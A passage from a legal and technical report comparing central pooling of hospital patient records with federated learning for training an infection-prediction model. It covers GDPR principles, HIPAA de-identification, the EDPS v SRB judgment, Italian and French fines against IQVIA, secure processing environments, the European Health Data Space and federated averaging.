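Article 5 sets out principles that apply even after a project has passed both tests. Four of them bear directly on a central copy.

#### Purpose limitation

Hospitals collected these records to treat patients, so training a model on them is a new purpose. A controller normally has to show under Article 6(4) that a new purpose is compatible with the original one, but Article 5(1)(b) presumes that scientific research is compatible if the controller has appropriate safeguards. The presumption also covers a hospital that gives records to another institution for that institution's own research. The controller still needs a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

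If the project is not research, the hospitals have to weigh the link between the original and new purposes, the context in which they collected the data, its sensitivity, the consequences for patients and the safeguards. Bürgler thinks compatibility is most likely when the new use is the next logical step from the old one, and warns that the criteria are vague. Using hospital A's records to reduce infections there might pass. A product for 50 unrelated hospitals probably would not, so purpose limitation can stop a commercial pool even though it allows a research pool with safeguards. Anyone who later wants to use a research pool for a non-research purpose must also do the compatibility test.

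#### Data minimisation

Hospitals may use only the data that the project needs. For research, Article 89(1) says they must use anonymous data if it is sufficient. If it isn't, they should replace names with codes. The EDPB accepts directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. The infection model does not need names, so A and B should remove them before copying anything, but they may need a code to link a patient's operation to a readmission three weeks later.

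Whether minimisation also rules out the central copy is a harder question. It does not forbid pooling, but it does require a justification. Bürgler argues that federated learning serves the principle better because it avoids duplicating the records. This is a reasonable argument for preferring federated learning, but Article 89(1) is about whether researchers can identify patients, and the EDPB lists federated databases and secure processing environments only as examples of safeguards. The argument is stronger against Hospital A, which relies on legitimate interest and must show that the processing is necessary. If training at each hospital would produce an equally good model, a regulator could reasonably ask why Hospital A needed the copy. The hospital would want evidence, such as a test in which the pooled model caught more infections.

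#### Storage limitation

Once the model is trained, it runs without the records, so the hospitals need a reason to keep the pool. The EDPB accepts that researchers may keep data to verify their results, for example during peer review. They may also keep data for later projects in a specified area if those projects are reasonably foreseeable. "Infections after surgery" would probably be specific enough, while "future AI research" would not. The hospitals must set the storage period, or at least the criteria for it, in advance and regularly review whether they still need the data. The storage limitation principle permits a pool with an end date or a defined research programme, but it comes close to forbidding a permanent, all-purpose one.

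#### Security

Pooling adds a target for thieves, and the hospitals' own systems remain targets. A thief who breaks into A's server could take 6,000 records today and 10,000 after pooling. Federated learning reduces the risks of interception during transfer, unauthorised access to a central store and mistakes in handling the data. Bürgler says it eliminates them, but each hospital still stores records and employs people who make mistakes. A small hospital may also have weaker security than a well-run central platform.

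The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. For 10,000 patients' health records, that standard is high but achievable. The EDPB suggests measures such as limiting access by role, keeping contact details apart from research data, and letting researchers work on the records remotely without downloading them. A project that cannot afford such measures should not pool records, but the security principle does not forbid pooling.

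### Telling the patients

Hospital A collected its records from its own patients, so Article 13 applies. Before using the records for research, A must tell those 6,000 people about the new purpose, early enough for them to consider it and object. A is also a controller of the 3,000 records it received from B, but Article 14 applies to those because A did not collect them from the patients.

Article 14 excuses A from informing B's patients individually if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB would consider the number of patients, the age of the data (it mentions datasets more than ten years old) and whether contact details are out of date. Article 13 has no such exception, but the EDPB's draft would let a hospital without usable contact details inform patients indirectly, through notices, advertising or patient groups. The draft cites a recital of the Digital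 Omnibus, a proposal that is not yet law. A hospital should not count on this option if it deleted the addresses while expecting to do research later.

None of this helps A and B much, because they treated these patients recently and know their addresses. At €2 a letter, writing to all 9,000 patients would cost €18,000, which is hard to call disproportionate for a project of this kind. The EDPB recommends that hospitals and researchers cooperate, so B could send its patients one letter that covers both its disclosure to A and A's research.

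Under Article 21, a hospital can refuse a patient's objection to the use of their records in research if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB extends this exception to private researchers whose interest coincides with the public's. The hospital still has to consider the patient's situation, such as a rare disease that might make them recognisable even without a name.

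### Joint controllers and the impact assessment

Hospitals that write a research protocol together are probably joint controllers, even those that never handle the pooled data. In one EDPB example, a consortium of university hospitals, a research institute and a drug company studies a lymphoma treatment. Each hospital keeps its own records and the partners query them through a shared interface. The partners are still joint controllers, so leaving the data in place would not avoid that status.

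Joint controllers must divide their responsibilities in an agreement and make that agreement available to patients. For example, B might answer questions from Swedish patients while A handles security. But the division does not limit patients' rights. A patient of B can still make a request to A or claim compensation from it, which gives each hospital a strong reason to check the others' work.

A vendor that trains the model as the hospitals' processor can choose technical details such as the software. If it then uses the pool for a second model of its own, it infringes the GDPR, becomes a controller for that use, and needs its own Article 6 basis and Article 9 exception. HIPAA's limits on business associates have a similar effect. In the EDPB's lymphoma example, the drug company also becomes solely responsible for any product development it later starts without the others.

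Before training starts, the hospitals also need a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires for large-scale processing of health data. The GDPR sets no number for "large-scale", but hospitals pooling the records of 10,000 surgical patients from three countries would take a risk by assuming the requirement doesn't apply to them. The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and set out the risks and the measures against them. The EDPB tells researchers to consider whether they are combining datasets, whether anyone could re-identify patients, and what harm could follow, such as stigma or discrimination. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the hospitals to consult the regulator before they begin.

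### The hospital in Ohio

The server's location matters a great deal for Hospital C. If the server is at Hospital A in Germany, C's 1,000 records enter the EU. The GDPR's transfer rules do not restrict this, although HIPAA must permit C to send them. Once the records arrive, the GDPR covers what A does with them, because it protects people whatever their nationality or residence. The American patients therefore gain GDPR rights against A that they do not have against C.

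The transfer rules apply when data leave the EU. Access counts as well as copying, so if C's researchers read A's and B's records from Ohio, the hospitals are transferring them. A and B could avoid a transfer by having their own staff train the model and giving C only the finished model, but this works only if the model contains no personal data.

If the hospitals put the server in Ohio instead, 9,000 European records have to cross the Atlantic. They would need one of the mechanisms in Chapter V of the GDPR, in addition to their basis and exception:

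- **An adequacy decision.** The European Commission can declare that a country protects data adequately. Its 2023 decision on the United States was limited to organisations that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which many non-profit hospitals cannot do.
- **Standard contractual clauses.** C would sign terms that the Commission has approved, and the hospitals would have to check that American law, including the government's powers to demand data, does not undermine them.
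- **Certification.** The EDPB (2026) approved the first European data protection seal for use in transfers in April 2026.
- **The patient's explicit consent to the transfer.** The hospital must first explain the risks. This is an exception for specific situations and a poor foundation for a pool that grows every month.

If C later passes the records to an American cloud company, that onward transfer needs protection too. In November 2026 the EDPB adopted a statement supporting other models of contractual clauses for such transfers. The transfer rules do not ban a pool in Ohio, but they give the hospitals a good practical reason to put it in Germany.

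### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, in which the member states' governments vote, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The institutions will then negotiate the final text.

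The most disputed change concerns AI training. The Council's Article 88bis would state that organisations may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, as many developers already do. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the new article would settle a legal argument about whether the law allows this, and the balancing test would remain.

By contrast, Max Schrems, founder of the Austrian privacy group noyb, calls the same text "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote. The group argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even when the data is decades old or concerns people who were never their customers. It also says that the safeguards the Council mentions, including the right to object, would apply anyway.

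Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the text, since a company that relies on legitimate interest has to meet the conditions attached to it. But noyb has a point about the practical effect, because once a law expressly endorses AI development as a legitimate interest, a regulator will find it harder to rule in favor of the people whose data is used.

According to White, the Irish ministers who led the negotiations said the package would cut compliance costs and make Europe more competitive while keeping high standards of privacy. Some business groups think the Council did too little. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes the Council as retreating from simplification. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) made a similar complaint about an earlier draft, in which much of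 the reform had moved into explanatory recitals and EDPB guidance.

Article 88bis would change very little for the three hospitals. It concerns Article 6, where A already had a good case, and health data would still need an exception under Article 9. The Council includes an exception for sensitive data in AI training, but according to Cornelißen it covers only data that end up in the training set incidentally. Developers may not collect such data on purpose, and must delete what they find if they can. This might help a company whose web-scraped text happens to mention someone's diabetes, but not A, which is collecting diabetes records deliberately.

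Two less prominent changes could matter more to hospitals. The first concerns coded records. Under the Commission's definition, information would not be personal for an organisation just because someone else could identify the person. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that this would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The Council left the definition alone but added an Article 25a, which would write into the GDPR much of the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidance on independent recipients and processors. Coded data would not be personal for a third party that could not identify the people concerned, but would become personal again if that party passed the data to someone who could.

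The second is a definition of scientific research, which the Commission proposed to add as Article 4(38) (Wyber, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, 2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early Council text had dropped the definition, but the Council Presidency proposed a principle-based version in a note, at the request of several governments. Science Europe, an association of research organisations, welcomes a definition in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* but wants it to depend on a project's methods rather than its expected contribution to innovation. The wording could decide whether a hospital's model qualifies for the easier rules on purpose and storage, and whether it can use a national research exception.

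## The case for pooling with identifiers removed or access controlled

Many developers would rather meet the legal conditions for pooling records than leave them where they are. Pooling is more convenient and lets developers see all the data together, so they catch mistakes they would otherwise miss.

### What developers gain from a single table

If all 10,000 records are on one server, a developer can train the infection model with ordinary software and, if it performs badly, change a setting and try again the same afternoon. In distributed training, every attempt needs compatible software running at three hospitals. If Hospital C's server is down, the others have to wait or train without its patients' records.

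Pooling also makes errors easier to find. Suppose Hospital B in Sweden records blood glucose in millimoles per litre and Hospital C in Ohio records it in milligrams per decilitre, so the same healthy reading is about 5 at B and 90 at C. A chart of the pooled values has two separate peaks, and an analyst can fix the units in minutes. If the records stay in the hospitals, the developer may see only that the model does poorly at B. A shared data format would prevent this error only if its designers had anticipated the difference in units.

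Checks for bias work in a similar way. Suppose 20 of the 200 infected patients are over 85, with 12 at A, six at B and two at C. If the model catches 10 of these 20 but 135 of the 180 younger patients, it is much worse for the very old, and no hospital could be confident of that from its own numbers. Distributed training still allows this check, because each hospital can send back its counts to be added up. But somebody has to think to ask for the split by age. A developer with pooled records can read those of the 10 patients the model missed and discover that most of them never had a fever. This is probably the best argument for pooling, since the most damaging faults in a model are often ones that nobody thought to test for.

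There are also already legal ways to pool records. American hospitals can use data aggregation or a limited data set, and European ones can use the GDPR's research provisions. Some regulators approve pools individually. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, handled 539 applications to process health data in 2025, according to its *Health data* (2026). The CNIL had earlier authorised the data company IQVIA to build one warehouse from the records of about 14,000 pharmacies and another from those of several thousand doctors.

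None of these benefits depends on the developer knowing patients' names, so the hospitals can remove identifying details from the records, control who sees the records, or do both.

### Safe Harbor

HIPAA's simpler de-identification method is known as Safe Harbor. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient, or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names
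- places smaller than a state, apart from the first three ZIP digits in areas with more than 20,000 people
- dates other than the year, and any age over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric identifiers
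- full-face photographs and comparable images
- any other unique number, characteristic or code, apart from the re-identification code that HIPAA allows

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge, which HHS interprets as clear and direct knowledge, that a patient is still identifiable. Leaving "former mayor" in the occupation field for a patient from a small town would be a problem under this standard. Having read that researchers sometimes re-identify such datasets does not count as actual knowledge.

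Safe Harbor is cheap and predictable, because a hospital can check its data against a list. It also gives patients a fair amount of protection. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, while the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%. If the 10,000 surgical patients were a random sample of residents, about four would be unique on the second combination, and adding diagnoses would make more of them unique.

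For a training set, the most obvious loss is dates. A record that gives only "surgery 2026, infection 2026" could describe a gap of five days or 200. The hospital can calculate the gap before removing the dates and store "infection 12 days after surgery", since the list covers dates but not lengths of time. But the model still can't learn that infections rise in summer or after weekend operations. If Hospital A introduced a new disinfection routine in June 2025, the developer can't separate that year's patients into those treated before and after it.

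Some medical images are harder to de-identify than others. A hip X-ray doesn't show the patient's face, but scanners often write the patient's name and the date into the file, and sometimes onto the image itself. Head scans are harder because software can reconstruct a recognisable face from them. Developers can remove the surface of the face from the scan, which does little harm to a model that looks for brain tumours but may ruin one that looks at eyes or sinuses.

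Free text is harder to de-identify. If each of the 10,000 patients has 20 notes with two identifiers in each, there are 400,000 identifiers to find, and software that catches 99% of them misses 4,000. Abbreviating identifiers doesn't help, because initials and the last four digits of a social security number both fail the test, according to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*. Many developers therefore drop the notes and lose remarks such as "wound looks red" that may be the earliest sign of an infection.

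### Expert Determination

Alternatively, the hospital can keep any kind of detail if an expert with suitable statistical knowledge determines that the risk of identification is very small, and documents the methods and results that justify this. The expert considers whether the anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. They need no particular degree or certificate, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

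HIPAA sets no number for "very small". The risk depends on the dataset and its environment, and the expert sets the limit (Network for Public Health Law, 2020). One expert might require every patient to share an age band, sex, region and month of surgery with at least ten others in the file. A stranger who knew those four facts about Maria Keller would then have at most a 1 in 11 chance of picking her record. Another expert might want groups of 20, or accept smaller ones if the recipient keeps the data on a locked-down server.

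An expert could allow the infection model's data to include the month of each surgery, or full dates that the hospital has shifted by a random number of days for each patient. The hospital has to pay the expert and wait for the findings. Sometimes it has to repeat the process, because some experts set an expiry date on their findings in case new data and techniques make patients easier to identify. Free text remains expensive because the expert has to estimate how many names the software missed.

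Grouping patients in this way is easier in a larger pool. Hospital C has only 1,000 surgical patients, so a woman in her nineties who had surgery in March may be the only one in its file, whereas a pool of 10,000 may contain several like her. If a vendor combines the records as the hospitals' business associate and then de-identifies them, it can keep more detail than if each hospital de-identified its own file first.

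### EDPS v SRB and the GDPR's test

The GDPR has no equivalent of either method. Its test depends on whether each holder of the data could realistically identify the people in it. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a banking case.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. The SRB replied that the comments were anonymous to Deloitte.

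The court accepted the SRB's point that coded data are not always personal for everyone. If the recipient has no realistic way to reverse the coding, the data may be anonymous for that recipient. But the SRB lost on the duty to inform. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the comments were personal for the SRB at that time. A hospital that plans to send coded records to an independent institute must therefore tell its patients about the institute, even if nobody there could identify them.

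The judgment did not settle the question for contractors. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the case concerned data shared with a processor, but the court could not take that into account. The EDPB's rule that a processor must adopt the controller's perspective is therefore its own reading of the law. That reading is sensible, because otherwise a hospital could take patients' data outside the GDPR by hiring a company to handle coded copies.

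### Three criteria for anonymity

The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines turn the judgment into a procedure that an organisation can follow in two ways. In the contextual approach, it works out who might get the data and what each of them could realistically do. This follows the legal standard exactly, but the organisation may overlook somebody's resources and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. In the simplified approach, it assumes that anyone might have access to any of the data and techniques. This is safer and less work, but it may treat data as personal when they are not. The EDPB suggests that organisations may want to combine the two, for example by starting with the simplified approach and looking at context only if they find a weakness.

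Both approaches use the same three criteria.

**No Record Isolation** means that no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. This is very hard to achieve with patient records. Suppose the pool lists each patient's sex, birth year (50 possible values), year of surgery (five), region (ten) and whether they have diabetes. That makes 10,000 possible combinations. If the 200 infected patients are spread fairly evenly among them, almost none will share a combination with another infected patient. Adding forty blood results per patient would make nearly every record unique. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) warns that detailed clinical and genomic profiles are especially vulnerable to this kind of isolation.

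**No Linkage** means that nobody can match a record to the same person's record in another dataset, with certainty or high likelihood. A laboratory that analysed Maria Keller's blood could match her 40 results to its own files, which contain her name.

**No Inference** means that nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about one person. If 4% of older patients with diabetes get an infection, a doctor can infer that a new patient in that group has a risk of about 4%. This doesn't violate the criterion, because the doctor is applying a general fact. A table showing that all three women born in 1931 in one district had the infection would violate it, because a neighbour who knew that one of them was in the data would learn her diagnosis. The EDPB treats trained AI models as a kind of aggregate data, so the criterion applies to them too.

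Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If the data fail one, the organisation has to investigate whether somebody could use the weakness to single out a patient and treat her differently. A unique row of blood results does not identify Maria Keller if nobody with access to it can find out whose blood it was.

The EDPB usually counts a law against re-identification as an obstacle to identification, unless there is evidence that people ignore it. A contract clause is not equivalent to a law and can only support technical protections. American practice relies much more on contracts, such as data use agreements and the contract in *Dinerstein* that forbade Google to identify patients. The EDPB also tells organisations not to rely on a recipient's lack of motive to identify people. It expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster, so a file that is anonymous in 2026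 may not be by 2030.

### One record under both laws

Suppose Maria Keller's record now reads: woman, born 1956, ZIP 432, surgery 2026, diabetes, infection on day 12, followed by 40 blood results. In Ohio, the record meets HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, and HIPAA does not require the recipient to sign anything.

If Hospital A in Germany had produced an equivalent record, its status would depend on the holder.

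| Who holds the record | HIPAA, for the Ohio record | GDPR, for the German record |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, which still has her full chart | Not PHI | Personal data, because the blood results lead back to the chart |
| A vendor that trains the model for the hospital | Not PHI | Personal data, because the hospital's knowledge counts |
| An independent institute with no other patient data | Not PHI | Possibly anonymous, if the institute has no realistic way to learn who she is |
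| Anyone, after the hospital posts the file online | Not PHI | Probably personal data, because her laboratory or a relative could recognise her |

The third case can easily change. If the institute is reasonably likely to pass the file to a company that could identify her, the record is personal data for the company, and the EDPB considers it indirectly personal for the institute too. A multinational team that cleans its data to HIPAA's standard and labels the result "de-identified" has therefore done little to establish whether the data is still personal under the GDPR. The EDPB tells controllers not to use the term "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

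### Italy's fine against IQVIA

On 23 September 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million over a database covering about one million patients of 800 general practitioners. IQVIA, which analyses health data for drug companies and others, had said the data were anonymous.

*Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the database worked. The doctors belonged to a scientific society and all used the same practice-management software. IQVIA paid the software company for an add-on that extracted patient records and sent them to a temporary database, and each doctor got the software free in return. Every six months the society received an extract for scientific work, while a second stream went through further privacy measures before entering IQVIA's own warehouse. Drug companies commissioned studies from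 that warehouse and received aggregated reports, not patient records.

IQVIA had removed the names, but each patient's code stayed the same, and the Garante found that this let IQVIA follow patients over the years. The records also contained each patient's year of birth, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations and location data. This combination made it possible to single out patients and re-identify them by reasonable means, so the data were personal.

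EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) lists the violations that followed from this: IQVIA had no appropriate legal basis for processing health data, did not inform patients adequately, set no proper retention periods, carried out no impact assessment and had inadequate security. The data went back to 2001, as imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026) reports. The database also contained names, tax codes, addresses or contact details for about 3,370 patients, and health data for about 3,080 of them. IQVIA had notified the Garante of a data breach, and the Garante merged that case with this one.

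The Garante also held that IQVIA was the controller from the moment the data left the doctors, because it had paid for the add-on and written the instructions for it. A vendor that builds the software for a hospital pool and decides what to extract and why may therefore be responsible for the original records, even if it looks only at the cleaned ones.

If IQVIA wants to continue, it has 120 days to comply. It must find a legal basis, inform patients, carry out an impact assessment and appoint the doctors as its processors. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the data independently of IQVIA, with safeguards that the Garante specifies. IQVIA would then receive no identifiable records, but the average doctor in the scheme has about 1,250 patients and probably no statistician. If every doctor also had to drop the permanent codes, researchers could no longer follow a patient's illness over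 the years.

The Garante treated the number of patients and the sensitivity of the data as aggravating factors when it set IQVIA's fine. It reduced the weight of these by crediting the company for cooperating and because doctors had stopped sending data in 2023. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

In 2023, before the IQVIA decision, the Garante had ruled against a similar database run by a company called THIN, which had hired an independent firm to try to re-identify the patients and had discarded any data that looked risky. Mondaq's *Did I Really Anonymize That Data* reports that the Garante still objected because a single code tied each patient's information together. The commentary replies that the GDPR's own definition depends on whether the person is identifiable. This is a fair criticism of a rule against codes as such,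 but it has less force against the IQVIA decision, which relies on the code together with the detail attached to it.

France's regulator, the CNIL, reached a similar conclusion in May 2026, when it fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million over the two data warehouses the CNIL had authorised. IQVIA argued that its data were anonymous under *EDPS v SRB*. The CNIL disagreed because of the unique codes and the depth of the data, and because the data could be combined with public information. It added that IQVIA had never disputed that the data were personal before the judgment, and had applied for authorisation on that basis.

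A pool for the infection model would be less revealing than either company database, because it would cover only one operation and the following month for each patient, rather than decades of family medicine records. Each patient would still need a code linking the operation to any later readmission. The hospitals could create new codes for this project and destroy the key once they have linked the records. Even so, it is safest to assume that the pool contains personal data.

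### Secure processing environments

If removing identifiers damages the data or fails to make them anonymous, the hospitals can keep the detail and control access instead. A secure processing environment is a platform where approved users analyse data that they cannot take away. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which users have defined roles and need permission to bring in outside data. The operator logs and monitors their work and decides how much computing power they get.

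For the infection model, the three hospitals would load their records onto the platform with codes in place of names. A developer would log in remotely, write the training program and run it on the platform's computers. She could examine the records of the ten missed infections, but she couldn't download them or match them against an outside list of names.

Anything she wants to take out goes through a review called an airlock. Suppose she asks to export a table of infections by hospital, age and sex, and one cell contains a single patient. The reviewer sends the table back, she merges two age groups, and the new version passes. If the output goes to a known recipient with similar controls, the reviewer can assess what that recipient could do with it. If she plans to publish it, Brännvall and colleagues think the simplified approach is the natural choice, because anyone might obtain it.

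Tables are easier to check for patient information than the trained model, which is what the developer mainly wants. The model may contain millions of weights, and no reviewer can check them by reading them. The operator can test the model with known attacks before release, but a failed attack may mean only that the test was too weak. Releasing the weights is also irreversible, since the recipient can copy them and examine them indefinitely. The operator could instead keep the model and answer queries from hospitals, which would let it withdraw the service if a problem emerged.

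Controlled access can change the legal status of the data as well as the risk. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. A friend who knew these details about a patient, and knew that she was in the table, could find her diagnosis. The institute limits access, prevents copying and has no list of the patients. It recognizes that human error or hacking could still leak the table, but concludes that the table is extremely unlikely to reach somebody who knows that a particular patient is in it. The EDPB cautions that access controls alone are not enough to make data anonymous, so this reasoning has to be checked against the actual data.

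Under HIPAA, the hospital still needs one of the usual permissions before an outside developer can see PHI on the platform. But an expert judging the risk of re-identification can take the platform's controls into account. A dataset with exact dates might be too risky to email to a company but acceptable on a platform that prevents the company from copying it.

### The European Health Data Space

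The EU intends to make this kind of access routine. The European Health Data Space, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, came into force on 26 March 2025. Its rules on secondary use, meaning uses other than the patient's own care, will apply to most kinds of health data from 26 March 2029, and to genomic data and a few other kinds from 26 March 2031. Article 53 lists the permitted purposes, including research that involves training, testing and evaluating algorithms. Article 54 prohibits others, such as marketing or using the data to set someone's insurance premium.

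Each member state will have at least one health data access body to handle applications. A developer who wants records for an infection model would go through these steps:

1. The developer applies to the access body, explaining the purpose, the data needed and the safeguards.
2. The access body decides within three months of receiving a complete application, though it can take three more if necessary.
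3. If it grants a permit, it requests the data from the hospitals, which normally have up to three months to supply them.
4. The access body puts the data into a secure processing environment, normally within two months.
5. The developer trains the model there and can download only non-personal data.

If each step took the full time normally allowed, the developer would wait about eight months between submitting a complete application and starting training. The access body provides anonymous data unless the developer shows that the purpose requires coded records. A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once. The developer must publish the results within 18 months of finishing.

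The biggest change is that, from 2029, hospitals will generally have to supply the data covered by a valid permit. At present, Hospital A can refuse to join a pool for any reason, including legal caution. The regulation also provides the exception that the GDPR requires for health data, which should reduce the differences between countries. The developer will still need an Article 6 basis, though, and member states can keep stricter safeguards for genetic data. If a model's weights count as personal data, the developer can't download them and the model has to stay on the platform.

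Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can opt back in later. An opt-out doesn't affect permits the access body has already granted. Member states may also allow some public-interest uses of opted-out data under strict conditions. An opt-out system is much easier for developers than asking for consent, since patients who ignore the letter stay in the dataset. If 5% of the 10,000 surgical patients opt out, the training data loses about ten of its 200 infections. The loss would matter more if most of those patients came from one community that distrusts the authorities.

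### Attackers, public trust and cost

Pooling records gives thieves an extra target, and controlling access doesn't remove it. The airlock is designed to stop authorised users from taking data away, but it doesn't stop an intruder who gains control of the server underneath. Official approval doesn't guarantee good security either. When the CNIL inspected IQVIA's French warehouses, neither had a way to analyse its access logs regularly for suspicious activity, and the doctors' warehouse did not require multi-factor authentication. IQVIA's systems held data on tens of millions of people. The company has since fixed these problems.

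Patients also have to trust a pool that they may never have heard of. In 2021 the NHS planned to collect family doctors' records from across England for planning and research. More than a million people opted out in one month, and the government postponed the plan. In France, the CNIL inspected four pharmacies after a television programme about IQVIA led to complaints, and found that none of them told customers where their data were going. The pharmacy software sent data to IQVIA even when customers had refused. Better security would not have helped with either problem. A pool's operators need to tell people what it does and respect their refusals, or they can lose patients whose data the model needs.

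Cost is the most practical objection. The platform needs staff to run it, check applicants and review every output, as well as the processors that large neural networks require. Under the European Health Data Space, access bodies can charge users fees to cover such costs. A national research programme can spread the expense over hundreds of projects, but three hospitals with one infection model cannot. Renting space on an existing platform would be better for them than building their own, but they would still have to prepare the records, move them there and persuade three legal departments to agree.

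## The case for training where the records already are

Hospitals that can't agree on or afford a shared platform can still use distributed training to build a model together. Supporters argue that this satisfies privacy law more easily than pooling records does, with little loss of accuracy.

### Federated averaging, step by step

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. The EU's data protection supervisor and its Spanish counterpart, EDPS and AEPD (2025), describe the process:

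1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records.
3. Each hospital returns its new weights, or the changes to them.
4. The coordinator combines them into one model.
5. The coordinator sends this model back to the hospitals, and the next round begins.

Training stops after a fixed number of rounds or once the model performs well enough. One hospital can act as coordinator. In some versions there is no coordinator, and the hospitals send weights directly to each other.

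In step 4, each hospital's weights count in proportion to its share of the patients. Sommers, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FedMann*, used this formula in a project with two American health systems:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / N

Here k is the number of hospitals, n₁ is the number of patients the first hospital trained on, w₁ is the weight it sent back, and N is the total number of patients.

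Suppose Hospital A returns 0.40 for the infection model's diabetes weight, B returns 0.50 and C returns 0.90. A has 6,000 patients, B has 3,000 and C has 1,000, so the new weight is (6,000 × 0.40 + 3,000 × 0.50 + 1,000 × 0.90) / 10,000 = 0.48. The coordinator does the same for every other weight, and all three hospitals start the next round from the averages.

A simple average of the three numbers would be 0.60. The formula gives C less influence because its 0.90 is based on only 20 infections and could easily be due to chance. But the difference could also be real, for example if C's diabetic patients are sicker, and the formula does not distinguish between the two cases.

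Averaging can give exactly the same result as pooling. If each hospital adjusts the model once using all its patients' records and sends back the result, the weighted average equals the model that a computer with all 10,000 records would have produced in one adjustment. But training can take thousands of adjustments, and exchanging weights after each one would be slow, so hospitals usually make many adjustments per round. Between exchanges, each hospital's model drifts towards what works for its own patients, and the average no longer matches the model that pooling would produce.

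### The argument under the GDPR

Supporters usually make their case one rule at a time. Bürgler's article does this most fully, and law firms and companies with a commercial interest have published shorter versions. For example, in *Federated learning in healthcare*, Vota, Pediconi and Liscio (2025), who all work for the health IT company Dedalus, present the technique as a way to address privacy concerns within existing hospital IT systems.

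For *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes* (2024), Lieftink, dos S Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed seven specialists in federated learning and seven in the GDPR about each of the regulation's seven data protection principles. The interviews took place in April and May 2021, and five of the 14 experts then joined a panel discussion. Half of the interviewees were based in the Netherlands. Six of the seven GDPR experts had no experience with federated learning, and six of the seven technical experts had none with the GDPR. Their agreement on a point is therefore weaker support than a ruling or a regulator's decision, because it shows only that the point seems right to people who mostly know one of the two fields.

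The experts agreed that distributed training serves **data minimisation** better than traditional methods, because the coordinator sees only what it needs to update the model. The EDPS and AEPD also count this as a benefit, but point out that distributed training doesn't change how much data each hospital uses locally. If the infection model doesn't need a patient's psychiatric history, A has to leave it out under either method.

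**Storage and purpose.** All 14 experts thought the method supports storage limitation, because it creates no second store of records to delete later. Several thought it also supports purpose limitation, because the hospitals have to approve each new task, whereas whoever holds a pool can run a new analysis on it. The vendor that wanted to train a second model for 50 other hospitals could not have started without asking A, B and C to run the training. This may be the most useful protection, because it doesn't depend on the vendor keeping a promise.

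**Data protection by design.** Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build the data protection principles into their systems from the start. Bürgler calls federated learning an example of this "in action", and argues that its lower risk also helps a hospital that relies on legitimate interest, because the hospital's interests must be weighed against the patients'. A hospital may not be able to use both arguments. If Article 25 required it to train this way, distributed training would be a safeguard the law already demands, and the hospital could not also count it in its favour in the balancing test.

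**Security.** Without a central store, a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. But the EDPS and AEPD warn that an attacker can look for the weakest participant, so every hospital has to be secure.

**Withdrawal of consent.** If a patient at B withdraws her consent after the records are pooled, A also has to find and delete her record. In distributed training only B has the record, so B deletes it and leaves her out of the next round. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning* lists this among the method's advantages for drug companies.

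Deleting the record does not remove her influence on the weights, though, and distributed training makes that influence harder to remove. Bürgler explains that the usual techniques for making a model "unlearn" someone need the training data or a detailed history of the training, and the coordinator has neither. Researchers have instead worked on removing a whole participant's contribution. For the infection model, that would mean discarding what the model learned from B's 60 infections to honour one patient's request.

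**Cross-border transfers.** If the coordinator is at Hospital C in Ohio, pooling would send 9,000 European records to the United States. In distributed training, A and B would send only updates, which for the tiny model in the earlier example are three numbers and a patient count per round. Hogan Lovells says this minimises exposure to the transfer rules. The rules would not apply if the updates are not personal data, but it is uncertain whether they are, because updates can sometimes leak details about patients.

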